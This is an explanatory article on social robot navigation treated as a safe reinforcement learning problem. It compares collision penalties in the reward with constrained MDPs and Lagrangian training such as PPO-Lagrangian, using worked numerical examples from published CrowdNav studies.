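# Social navigation as a safe reinforcement learning problem: collisions with people as constraint costs

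## The navigation task and its formal statement

Social navigation is the problem of getting a robot to reach a goal, or follow a person, through space it shares with people, without hitting or unduly disturbing them. Hospital delivery carts and airport guide robots both have to solve it. Engineers have tried hand-written rules of motion, and planners that solve a new optimisation problem several times a second. Since the late 2010s many have turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a robot's behaviour by trial and error, mostly in simulation, guided by a numerical score. Reinforcement learning appeals partly because a trained network turns sensor data into a movement within milliseconds, as Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*.

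A training algorithm works only with numbers, so the designer has to decide how to turn "do not hit or crowd anyone" into a number. The designer can subtract points from the robot's score for a collision, keep a separate tally of unsafe events and cap it, or leave the score alone and check every movement while the robot runs. Researchers disagree about which of these works best and about what the numbers should measure.

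### One episode in CrowdNav

That task usually comes from CrowdNav, a two-dimensional simulator that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) built for *Crowd-Robot Interaction*. *Improving robot navigation in crowded environments using intrinsic rewards* (2023) lists seven earlier studies that use it. The robot and the people are discs on a bare floor. In the original scenario, the people start around a circle of radius 4 m and cross to the opposite side. *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2022) made the scene harder, with up to 20 people and random starts and goals in a 12 m by 12 m square. Later papers call its planner CrowdNav++ and use it as a baseline.

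Yao and colleagues keep the square and the 20 people, or about one person per 7 square metres. Their robot has a radius of 0.2 m and a top speed of 1.0 m/s. An earlier preprint of the same work, *SoNIC* by Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives the rest of the setting. The people have radii between 0.3 and 0.5 m and top speeds between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s, so many of them can walk faster than the robot. The robot's goal lies 8 to 12 m from its start, which would take about ten seconds to reach on an empty floor. Every five time steps, a person has an even chance of getting a new goal, and with it a new direction and speed.

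At each time step, the robot observes its own position, velocity, heading, radius, top speed and goal location, along with information about the people. Chen and colleagues let the robot observe each person's position, velocity and radius, but not their destination or preferred speed. Liu and colleagues limit the sensor to 5 m and add a forecast of where each person in range will be over the next few steps. Yao and colleagues add a numerical estimate of each forecast's likely error.

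The robot's action is a velocity command $(v_x, v_y)$, which gives its velocity in metres per second along each axis of the floor. The simulator applies the command immediately, with no inertia or turning circle, so the new position is the old one plus the velocity times the length of the step. Li and Garcke (2026), who use the same crowd in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, set the step at 0.25 s, so an episode that runs to the 50 s limit contains 200 commands. Some studies instead have the robot choose from a fixed set of movements; Chen and colleagues used 80, combining five speeds with sixteen headings. Real robots can't follow velocity commands as exactly as simulated discs do. When Yao and colleagues moved their policy to a small robot, they chose one with wheels that allow sideways motion, but they still had to clip and smooth the commands.

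An episode ends when the robot reaches its goal, touches a person (the distance between their centres falls below the sum of their radii), or runs out of time.

### How the simulated people move

Nearly all the pedestrians in this literature follow one of two rules. One is optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA). For each neighbour, ORCA rules out the velocities that would bring the two discs into contact within a short time, assuming that the neighbour will make half of the correction. It then picks the remaining velocity closest to the pedestrian's preferred velocity.

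The social force model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995, treats a walker as a particle. One force pulls the walker toward the goal, and other people exert forces that push the walker away, more strongly the nearer they are. The sum of these forces changes the walker's velocity.

The two rules produce different crowds. Yao and colleagues plotted both and found that ORCA pedestrians turn more sharply and pass closer to one another. Most studies train with ORCA. They usually have the simulated people avoid each other but ignore the robot, so that it cannot learn a policy that forces everyone to yield, as *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. Either rule can also steer the robot, so both also serve as baselines. Liu and colleagues warn that both need careful tuning and tend to fail when their assumptions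 don't hold. Neither rule, in its basic form, models distracted walkers or people who stop suddenly to look at a map.

### The Markov decision process

Three terms turn the episode into mathematics. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes, $s$, to what it does, $a$; the notation allows for chance, so the policy may give several commands some probability each. The reward $R_t$ is the number the robot receives at step $t$. The return is the total of those numbers over the episode, usually with later ones counting for less:

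$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} R_t$$

Here $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 10 that arrives after 70 steps adds only about 4.9 to the return, so discounting favours policies that reach the goal sooner. Yao and colleagues give a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and 2 for every metre of progress towards it, and subtract a fixed amount for a collision. Without discounting, a robot that starts 10 m away and arrives safely receives about 30 by any route, because each metre it moves away from the goal subtracts 2 and each metre back adds 2.

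A Markov decision process (MDP) combines these pieces into a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. It is called "Markov" because it assumes that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the crowds and chance events that could occur in an episode.

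In CrowdNav, the pedestrians' behaviour is part of the transition rule, which the robot can learn about only through experience. If the pedestrians follow the social force model instead of ORCA, the MDP changes even though the floor, the robot and the reward stay the same. The best policy for the first MDP may be poor for the second.

An MDP also assumes that the robot observes the whole state, but people's destinations are hidden and the robot's sensor has a limited range. Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2025) therefore state the problem as a partially observable MDP in *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance*. Many other papers call the problem an MDP and design the network to compensate for the missing information. Liu and colleagues, and later Yao and colleagues, feed in forecasts of people's movements and use a recurrent network, which carries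 a memory from step to step.

### The constrained version

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number at each step. Besides the reward $R_t$ there is a cost $C_t$, which records unsafe events or states and stays out of the reward. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} C_t\right] \le d$$

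The goal is to find the policy with the highest average total reward per episode among those whose average total cost per episode is at most $d$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over episodes in which the robot follows policy $\pi$. The designer chooses the cost limit $d$ before training. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

The simplest cost $C_t$ is 1 at the step when the robot touches someone and 0 at every other step. The episode stops at the first contact, so its total cost is either 0 or 1, and the average total cost is the probability of a collision. A limit of $d = 0.03$ then permits, on average, three collisions in a hundred episodes. Yao and colleagues trained one comparison policy in *SoNIC* under that limit. For their own method, they measured cost by how far the robot enters a zone around each person and allowed a total of roughly 0.16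 m per episode.

The formula rules out any policy whose cost exceeds $d$, however quickly it reaches the goal. Below that limit, cost has no weight, so a policy with 2.9 collisions per hundred episodes beats one with 0.5 if it collects slightly more reward.

The limit also applies to an average over episodes. A robot that enters people's zones by 0.16 m in every episode satisfies the 0.16 m limit, and so does one that stays clear in nine episodes out of ten and accumulates 1.6 m in the tenth. Most people would care which of the two robots they met, but the constraint treats them the same.

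In *SoNIC*, Yao and colleagues write the constraint with an equals sign instead of the usual "at most". They describe the aim as keeping the expected cumulative cost below a threshold, so they intend the usual constraint. However, their training procedure pulls the average cost towards the limit from above or below.

### How studies score a policy

Once training is over, researchers run the policy through a large number of fresh episodes and count. Five measures recur.

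| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of episodes in which the robot reaches its goal, without a collision, before the time limit |
| Collision rate | Share of episodes in which the robot touches a person |
| Timeout rate | Share of episodes in which time runs out first |
| Navigation time | Average time to the goal, over successful episodes only |
| Intrusion time ratio | Share of time steps in which the robot occupies people's true future positions, averaged over all episodes |

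Each episode ends in exactly one way, so the first three add up to 100%. Yao and colleagues test each trained policy on 1,250 episodes, so a collision rate near 3% has a sampling error of about half a percentage point, not counting variation between training runs.

Success is a less reliable measure than it looks because the standard CrowdNav square has no walls. Li and Garcke checked the successful runs of CrowdNav++ and found that in 16.1% of them the robot had left the square to go around the crowd instead of through it. For a robot controlled by ORCA, the share was 31.8%. They then added walls, counted leaving the square as a collision, and retrained CrowdNav++. Its success rate was 74.5%, compared with a reported 87.0% without walls. Every figure from the simulator without walls may be affected by these detours, by an amount that will vary between methods.

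Timeouts mostly reflect the opposite fault, called freezing, in which the robot stops because it classifies every available motion as unsafe. The timeout rate also depends on the time limit. Zhou and colleagues set the limit at 30 s and Yao and colleagues set it at 50 s, so their timeout rates are not directly comparable.

Average navigation time can make a bad policy look good because it excludes failed episodes. In one of Yao and colleagues' tests, with pedestrians walking in tight groups, a robot controlled by the social force model reached its goal in only 2.56% of episodes. Its average time was 9.41 s, the fastest in the table by more than five seconds, presumably because it arrived only when the route was short or clear. The times are also better for ranking methods than for predicting a real robot's progress. The best policy in the standard test averaged 17.54 s over a path of 24.27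 m, or about 1.4 m/s, although the robot's stated top speed was 1.0 m/s.

The intrusion time ratio measures how polite the robot is by the share of an episode's steps it spends in somebody's way. Researchers can compute it only after the simulation has shown where everybody went, whereas the robot must act on forecasts. A robot may keep well away from every forecast position and still score badly because the forecasts were wrong. A slower robot can also get a lower ratio without intruding any less, since five steps in somebody's way are 10% of a 50-step episode but only 5% of a 100-step one.

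### Where designers part

Almost everyone in the field would accept the task as described so far, but they disagree on three choices. The first is whether to put the avoidance requirement in the reward, in a separate cost, or in a component that acts after training. The second is what to measure. Contact, closeness, time spent in someone's path and the force of an impact are different quantities, and they can rank two policies differently. The third is how strictly to enforce the requirement, which could apply on average over many episodes, in the worst few episodes, or at every step.

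These choices lead to four approaches to safety. In the oldest, designers penalize poor avoidance in the reward, with a weight they fix themselves. In the constrained approach, they treat it as a separate cost and keep the average of that cost below a limit, as in the CMDP above. Designers most concerned about rare bad episodes either limit the worst outcomes or add a safety filter that replaces dangerous commands while the robot runs. Others think distance and contact are the wrong starting point, and define safety by the harm a person could suffer, who is responsible for an encounter, and the social norms of the place.

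## Avoidance as a penalty in the reward

The oldest way to teach a robot to keep clear of people, and still the most common, is to subtract points when it fails. Chen and colleagues gave CrowdNav this reward, which many later papers have copied or adapted:

| What happens during the step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot reaches its goal | +1 |
| The robot touches someone | −0.25 |
| The robot comes within 0.2 m of someone without touching them | $-(0.2 - d_t)/2$ |
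| Anything else | 0 |

Here $d_t$ is the smallest gap, in metres, between the robot's edge and anyone else's during the step. The graded penalty applies at every step the robot spends within 0.2 m of someone, falling from 0.1 at contact to zero at 0.2 m. At 0.1 m the robot loses 0.05 a step, so with steps of 0.25 s, moving alongside someone at that distance for 1.25 seconds adds up to the same penalty as hitting them. A collision is still worse overall, because it ends the episode before the robot can earn the reward of 1.

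Zhou and colleagues trained with this same reward in 2025. They intended the 0.25 penalty as a strong deterrent, the graded term as mild encouragement to keep a comfortable distance, and the reward of 1 as reinforcement for finishing the task.

The numbers go back to *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016). This MIT paper, by a different Chen, introduced a method called CADRL. The MIT group first wrote avoidance as a strict constraint, minimising the expected time to the goal provided that no two agents ever touch. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so they turned it into a reinforcement learning problem and replaced the constraint with penalties. As printed, their graded penalty is larger for a gap of 19 cm than for a gap of 1 cm, which is probably a misprint. CADRL improved on ORCA's time to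 the goal by more than 26%. In a sequel, *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), simulated agents learned to pass on the right and overtake on the left. The reward was already a convention when Chen and colleagues adopted it from these two papers for CrowdNav.

### Recent variants

*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward of 1 for reaching the goal but subtracts 0.5 for hitting a person and 0.05 for hitting an obstacle. It also multiplies the graded penalty by the length of the time step, which makes it a quarter of CrowdNav's, and adds small terms for progress and smooth turning. The robot, JESSI, works from laser scans instead of receiving people's positions directly. In simulated tests across nine layouts, the version that kept the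 most distance from people hit a person in 0.0% of episodes and an obstacle in 1.8%. That gap fits the ten-to-one weighting, but it may also reflect the fact that the simulated people in these tests could see the robot and step around it.

Other designers reward specific manners. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, wanted a robot that stops and waits when somebody crosses in front of it. They define a zone that reaches 1.5 m ahead of the robot and spans 90 degrees. If the nearest person in the zone is at distance $d$, the urgency is $u = (1.5 - d)/1.5$. The reward for yielding at each step is then

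$$r_{\text{yield}} = \begin{cases} +0.1\,u & \text{if the robot's speed } v \text{ is at most } 0.1 \text{ m/s} \\ -0.1\,u\,v & \text{if it is moving faster} \end{cases}$$

The robot also loses 50 points for hitting a person when it could have stopped, 3.5 for other contact with a person, 30 for hitting an obstacle and 9 for running out of time.

Rewarding a robot for stopping near people risks teaching it to wait instead of reaching its goal. A robot that stands still 0.75 m from someone receives a reward of 0.05 per step and a time penalty of 0.02, for a net gain of 0.03. Over a full episode of 500 steps, it gains 15 points, more than the 9 it would lose for never arriving. The best policy did not learn to do this, since it timed out in only 0.7% of test episodes, but the designers had to make arriving worth more than waiting.

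Even papers that state avoidance as a constraint may train with penalties. Xiao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Navigate Socially Through Proactive Risk Perception*, define the task as finding the optimal path on which the robot never overlaps with a person or an obstacle. But their training reward is a weighted sum without this constraint. Following Falcon, an earlier navigation system, they subtract points for collisions, for each person within 2 m, and for coming within 5 cm of a person's probable path.

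### The case for penalties

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms take a single reward at each step. Subtracting a penalty still leaves a single number, so the designer can use any of these algorithms. Vaglio and colleagues trained the same network on the same reward with three of them: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small, capped steps; soft actor-critic (SAC), which also encourages varied behaviour; and truncated quantile critics (TQC), which builds on SAC and discards the highest estimates of future reward.

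When one reward covers both collisions and arrival, the algorithm also needs only one value estimate. Most of these algorithms train a second network, or a second branch of the same one, to predict the return from the current situation, and use its predictions to identify which actions were better than expected. A separate cost usually requires a second estimate, with its own errors, and a rule for combining the two.

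Penalties and bonuses can also speed up learning. A robot that moves at random through a crowd almost never reaches its goal, so it learns very little from a reward given only at the end. Designers therefore add smaller rewards and penalties along the way, a technique called reward shaping. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, in *Improving robot navigation in crowded environments using intrinsic rewards*, state that crowd navigation always relies on it. Sathyamoorthy, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *DenseCAvoid*, give 20 points for reaching the goal, 10 for each intermediate waypoint and 2.5 for every metre of progress, and subtract 20 for a collision. They report that the waypoints speed up training.

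Reward shaping can change what the robot learns as well as how fast it learns. Before discounting, a progress reward adds the same total to every safe route, but it also offsets the penalty for a collision. Under the DenseCAvoid reward, a robot that hits someone after 8 m of progress gains 20 points for the progress and loses 20 for the collision. Ignoring the other terms, its total is the same as that of a robot that never moved, and reaching a single waypoint on the way would make it higher.

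Not every penalty gives frequent feedback. Xiao and colleagues argue that Falcon's penalties teach the robot only after it has come too close to a person. As a side task during training, they had the network predict a risk score for each person, which rises from 0 at 4 m to 1 at 2 m. In a competition set in scanned buildings, their robot hit a person in 33.0% of episodes, compared with 39.2% for Falcon. This improvement came from the extra training in perception, with the penalties unchanged.

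The best evidence for the simple approach comes from a CrowdNav experiment in which Chen and colleagues had the simulated people ignore the robot. They also removed the graded penalty, leaving only the reward of 1 for reaching the goal and the penalty of 0.25 for a collision. Their best two policies each completed all 500 test episodes without a collision. That result is statistically compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.6%, and the simulated crowd was easier than the 20-person square that later papers adopted.

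### The exchange rate inside a penalty

If collisions add a penalty to the reward, a robot maximizing that reward may still risk hitting someone when doing so saves enough time. The larger the penalty, the less risk a given time saving can justify.

Suppose a robot has two routes. On the safe route it never hits anyone, and after discounting, the 1 for reaching the goal is worth 0.90. The other route is faster, so arrival is worth 0.95, but there is a probability $p$ of hitting someone on the way. Counting the collision penalty at its full value, the faster route has the higher expected return when

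$$0.95(1-p) - 0.25p > 0.90, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{0.05}{1.20} \approx 4.2\%.$$

A robot that maximises this reward should take the faster route even if it hits someone on one trip in 25. If the designer gives 10 for reaching the goal and subtracts 20 for a collision, the same calculation gives a threshold collision rate of about 1.7%.

In general, let $V_{\text{fast}}$ and $V_{\text{safe}}$ be the discounted values of arriving by each route when the goal is worth 1, let $g$ be the actual goal reward, and let $c$ be the size of the collision penalty. The highest collision probability at which the faster route still wins is

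$$p^{*} = \frac{V_{\text{fast}} - V_{\text{safe}}}{V_{\text{fast}} + c/g}.$$

Only the ratio of the penalty to the goal reward matters, so multiplying both by ten changes nothing. The table shows the formula's results for the two routes above, without shaping terms.

| Goal reward and collision penalty | Highest collision probability accepted |
|---|---|
| +1 and no penalty | 5.3% |
| +1 and −0.25 (Chen and colleagues) | 4.2% |
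| +1 and −0.5 (Van Der Meer and colleagues) | 3.4% |
| +20 and −20 (Sathyamoorthy and colleagues) | 2.6% |
| +10 and −20 | 1.7% |
| +1 and −49 | 0.1% |

In the first row, there is no collision penalty, but the robot would still refuse a collision risk above 5.3% because a collision ends the episode and forfeits the goal. CrowdNav's penalty of 0.25 lowers that threshold only to 4.2%, so most of the deterrence in the standard reward comes from the lost goal.

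The threshold also depends on the situation. If a long detour lowers the safe route's value to 0.70, the faster route has the higher value under the standard reward up to a collision probability of about 21%. This trade saves the robot time by putting a pedestrian at risk, which weakens the possible defence that people also accept more risk when more is at stake.

Published values give similar results to the round numbers in the example. Chen and colleagues discount by a factor of 0.9 per second for a robot with a preferred speed of 1 m/s, so arriving after 10.5 s is worth about 0.33 and arriving one second sooner is worth about 0.37. Saving that second therefore justifies a collision risk of about 6%. A robot that never moves receives no reward, so setting out is better unless the chance of a collision is above 57%.

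Rewards for self-driving cars have the same problem. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculates, for nine published rewards, how often a car would have to crash before it scored higher by staying parked than by driving. Even under the most cautious of these, driving would score higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States.

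It seems unlikely that anyone chose these numbers to reflect an acceptable risk of collision. Chen and colleagues took theirs from earlier work. Vaglio and colleagues chose their weights through trial runs so that no term would dominate the others. Zhou and colleagues give safety the largest weight when they evaluate trained policies (0.40, against 0.25 for success), but in their training reward, the penalty for a collision is a quarter the size of the reward for reaching the goal.

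The leniency can be defended as deliberate, because a learner penalised too heavily for crashes at the start may never gather the experience it needs. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests other ways to avoid this problem, such as starting from a reasonably good policy or using extra rewards that stop before training ends. In crowd navigation, Chen and colleagues have already used the first approach, training their network to imitate 3,000 episodes of ORCA before any trial and error began.

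A low collision penalty doesn't always produce a reckless robot. The exchange rate between time and collision risk matters only where speed and safety conflict, and in a light crowd the quickest route may also be the clearest. This probably helps explain how a reward under which saving a second is worth a 6% risk of collision could produce policies with no collisions in 500 episodes. The conflict should become more common as the crowd gets denser.

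### Why a larger penalty is no simple cure

If a penalty of 0.25 is too lenient, it can be raised. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is safe and also solves the problem with avoidance written as a constraint. The required penalty depends on the rewards at stake, the discount rate, and the longest possible time between a failure becoming unavoidable and the failure occurring. Discounting shrinks the penalty over that interval, so the required penalty grows exponentially with the interval's length. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, a collision 2 s away counts for 81% of its penalty and one 20 s away for 12%.

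For a small robot that can stop almost at once, the interval is usually short. A crowd poses a greater difficulty because there may be no perfectly safe course. If people ignore the robot and can walk faster than it can, every way of crossing the room may carry some chance of contact, and a large enough penalty then makes not crossing the best choice.

That happens soon, as the penalty of 49 in the table shows. This penalty limits the robot to a collision risk of one in a thousand when a slightly slower, perfectly safe route is available. If the only alternative is to stay put, and nobody will walk into a stationary robot, then with arrival worth 0.33, setting out is worthwhile only when the chance of a collision is below about 0.7%. In the CrowdNav experiment where people ignored the robot, two older designs that Chen and colleagues trained for comparison hit someone in 3% and 22% of episodes.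 At those rates, a robot with a penalty of 49 would do better by not setting out.

Early in training the robot is clumsy and collides often, so it may learn to avoid people altogether before it learns to pass them well. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues saw something similar when they added random noise to the network's weights to encourage exploration. The noise made it dangerous to be near people, and the robot learned to keep away from them. In their main test scenario, it took an average of 13.97 s to reach the goal with the noise and 11.32 s without it, and its success rate was no better (93.7% against 94.0%). This is only indirect evidence about penalty size, because they changed the noise and not the penalty, but it does show that a robot can become much slower around people without becoming safer.

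Large penalties also make the value estimate harder to learn. Suppose a robot collides in 1% of episodes and, ignoring discounting, earns 1 in the rest. With a penalty of 0.25, the standard deviation of its return is about 0.12. With a penalty of 49, it is about 5, which is 40 times as large. The number of episodes needed to estimate an average to a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the second case needs 1,600 times as many. The network still has to learn that one safe route is worth 0.05 more than another, but that difference is now tiny beside the effect of a single collision. Many value networks train by minimising squared error, which gives the rare collisions even more weight. This argument rests on arithmetic alone, as none of the experiments described here raised only the penalty to measure its effect on training.

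The penalty is only one of several things that determine how often a robot hits people. In Chen and colleagues' tests, two older designs collided in 3% and 22% of episodes, while two others with the same reward never collided. The designs differed in how the network combined information about the people around the robot. Vaglio and colleagues kept the network and reward fixed and changed the algorithm. Episodes ended in a collision with an obstacle, or with a person the robot could have stopped for, 3.3% of the time with PPO, 10.1% with SAC and 14.6% with TQC. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues kept the collision penalty the same and raised the success rate from 94.0% to 97.1% by giving the robot a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations during training.

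A designer who wants at most one collision in a hundred trips therefore can't calculate the right penalty in advance. The formula for $p^{*}$ gives the risk an ideal policy would accept in a single choice between two known routes, which may be far from the collision rate of a trained network in a crowd. The designer has to guess a penalty, train the robot, count the collisions and try again, and may have to repeat the search whenever the crowd, the network or the algorithm changes.

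## Avoidance as a constraint on expected cost

With a CMDP, the designer sets a limit on an unsafe quantity, and the training algorithm, rather than the designer, searches for the penalty weight that keeps the robot within that limit.

### The case for separating cost from reward

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers adopt this formulation as the standard. They start from safety engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from circumstances that lead to harm. Engineers already write such requirements as limits. A hospital manager can judge a limit such as "no more than three contacts in a hundred trips" without knowing anything about the reward.

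The main objection to including collisions in a single reward is that the designer has to guess the weight of the collision penalty, then train the robot to see what behavior that weight produces. Another objection is that a fixed weight does nothing to keep the robot safe while it is still learning, even if the final policy is safe.

A separate cost should also carry over between tasks. Hitting a person is equally bad whether the robot is delivering linen or guiding a passenger, so both tasks can use the same cost function. A collision penalty in the reward would have to be rescaled to each task's goal reward.

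Ray and colleagues also argue that most safety requirements have a saturation point, marked by the constraint's limit, below which further reductions in cost no longer make the system meaningfully safer. This argument applies better to keeping distance from people than to avoiding collisions. Passing someone at 1.5 m is hardly safer than passing at 1.2 m, but reducing collisions from three to one in a hundred trips is plainly an improvement.

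Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that it only moves the difficulty, since somebody still has to write the cost function and may do it badly. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs. They also conjecture that splitting instructions into "do" and "don't" makes the "don't" part easier to learn. The objection is still serious for robots that move among people, because researchers don't agree on what the cost should measure.

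### From a limit to a weight

Write $J_R(\pi)$ and $J_C(\pi)$ for the average total reward and cost per episode under policy $\pi$, and $d$ for the cost limit, as before. The Lagrangian combines all three in one expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, which acts as the weight on the cost. To see why this expression captures the constraint, imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy's cost exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can drive $L$ down without end by raising $\lambda$. If the cost is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $J_R(\pi)$. Choosing the policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the same as solving the original problem:

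$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ L(\pi, \lambda).$$

In practice, the training algorithm alternates between improving the policy with $\lambda$ fixed and adjusting $\lambda$. While $\lambda$ is fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so it does not affect how policies compare. The policy step is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning with the penalised reward $R_t - \lambda C_t$. Unlike a fixed penalty weight, $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

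The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much reward each unit of cost cancels. In *SoNIC*, Yao and colleagues give 2 points of reward per metre of progress and assign 2.5 units of cost per metre of intrusion at each step. Entering someone's zone by 10 cm for one step therefore cancels the reward for 1.25 cm of progress at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 12.5 cm at $\lambda = 1$.

### PPO-Lagrangian step by step

Ray and colleagues combined this scheme with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that changes a policy in small, capped steps. Yao and colleagues also use the resulting method, PPO-Lagrangian.

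To collect experience for training, the program first runs the current policy in many simulated crowds at once (128 in *SoNIC*) and records the reward and the cost of every step separately.

The algorithm then fits two value estimates, called critics, one for reward and one for cost. Training reduces the squared difference between each prediction and a target computed from the recorded episodes. In *SoNIC*, the reward critic shares some layers with the policy, while the cost critic is a separate network that learns at half the rate.

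An action's advantage, computed from a critic's predictions, is how much the action's result exceeds what the critic predicted for that situation. Suppose a robot cuts in front of a pedestrian. Before the move, the reward critic predicted 12 more points. The robot gains 0.5 during the step, and the critic still predicts 12 from the new position, so, ignoring discounting, the reward advantage is $0.5 + 12 - 12 = 0.5$. The cost critic had predicted 0.6. The move adds 0.4 in cost immediately and raises the prediction to 1.0, so the cost advantage is $0.4 + 1.0 - 0.6 = 0.8$. A positive cost advantage means the move was worse than predicted. Yao and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate, based on the same principle, that averages over several lengths of look-ahead.

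The next step combines the two advantages into one number:

$$A = \frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With $A_R = 0.5$ and $A_C = 0.8$, setting $\lambda = 0.1$ gives $A = 0.42/1.1$, or about 0.38, so the update makes cutting in more likely. At $\lambda = 1$, $A = -0.3/2 = -0.15$, and the update makes it less likely. The sign changes at $\lambda = 0.625$. The denominator doesn't affect the sign, but it stops the updates from growing with $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is very large, $A$ is close to $-A_C$, so training reduces cost and the goal has almost no effect.

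PPO then updates the policy. For each recorded action, it divides the probability under the new policy by the probability under the old one, and multiplies that ratio by $A$. It caps the benefit of changing the ratio to prevent one batch of episodes from changing the policy too much. *SoNIC* uses a setting of 0.08, so raising a good action's probability more than 8% above its old value doesn't further increase the quantity that PPO maximises.

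Finally, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier. If $\bar{C}$ is the average cost over recent episodes and $\eta$ is the step size, then

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{C} - d)\big).$$

Yao and colleagues start $\lambda$ at 0.1 and use a cost limit of 0.4 and a step size of 0.0016. If the average cost is 1.4, a plain gradient step raises $\lambda$ by $0.0016 \times (1.4 - 0.4) = 0.0016$. If the excess stayed at 1, $\lambda$ would take nearly 330 updates to pass 0.625, the point above which cutting in is no longer favoured. Raising $\lambda$ slowly gives the policy time to respond, but it also allows many episodes of excess cost.

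The scheme extends to several costs. In *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to follow one person through a crowd of 39 others. They set separate limits for falling behind, crowding other people and approaching obstacles, so they needed three multipliers and four critics. They used the rule above for the two safety costs. Because a robot can also follow too closely, they wanted the following cost to stay at its target, so they let its multiplier go negative, which turns the penalty for distance into a reward. The critics are needed only in training, so the extra costs don't slow the trained robot down.

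Neither group removed safety from the reward completely. Yao and colleagues still subtract 20 points for a collision and add 10 for reaching the goal, and they say they don't claim to replace reward shaping. Their constraint governs how the robot behaves near people, in addition to the collision penalty.

When they changed the limit in their training runs, the average cost settled near the new value. But their comparison policy, which had a 3% limit on collisions, collided in 5.71% of test episodes in the same kind of crowd, nearly twice the limit. They attribute its weak performance to the cost signal, which arrives only when an episode ends.

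### How a limit relates to a fixed penalty

If training at a fixed $\lambda$ is the same as training with a penalty, a designer who guessed the right $\lambda$ at the start might lose nothing by using a fixed penalty. A small example shows how far this is true.

Suppose a robot has only two routes. The slow one earns a reward of 10 at no cost, and the fast one earns 14 at a cost of 1. The expected cost per trip must not exceed 0.4. The robot does best within this limit by choosing at random, taking the fast route on 40% of trips, for an average reward of $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 14 = 11.6$. The table gives the value of the Lagrangian for each route.

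| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Slow route | Fast route | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 12.0 |

The last column reaches its minimum, 11.6, at $\lambda = 4$. This equals the best reward available within the limit, so the duality gap, which is the difference between the two, is zero. The multiplier also measures the trade-off between performance and safety at the current limit. Raising the limit from 0.4 to 0.5 would add $4 \times 0.1 = 0.4$ to the average reward.

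Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning under certain conditions, even though these problems lack the convexity that usually guarantees it. Their proof describes each policy by how often it visits each combination of situation and action, with later visits counting for less. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Any weighted average of two policies' frequencies also belongs to some policy, so for any two policies there is another whose reward and cost are both halfway between theirs, and this property is enough to make the duality gap zero.

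Limits and weights therefore produce the same set of best trade-offs, so a constraint can't give a better optimum than a perfectly chosen penalty. Its advantage is that the designer can state the requirement as a limit and leave the algorithm to find the weight. Paternain and colleagues note that the relation between a limit and its matching weight is far from simple, and that a limit is often much easier to specify.

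The theorem holds when rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every expected cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition). If a cost can't be negative, no policy can go below a limit of zero, so the theorem doesn't cover the natural demand that a robot never collide with anyone.

The theorem also covers every possible policy, including those that act at random. If the robot in the example had to take the same route every time, it could earn only 10 within the limit, while the lowest value in the table would still be 11.6, leaving a gap of 1.6. Yao and colleagues train with random noise in the robot's actions and remove it for testing, so the policy they test isn't quite the one whose cost they constrained.

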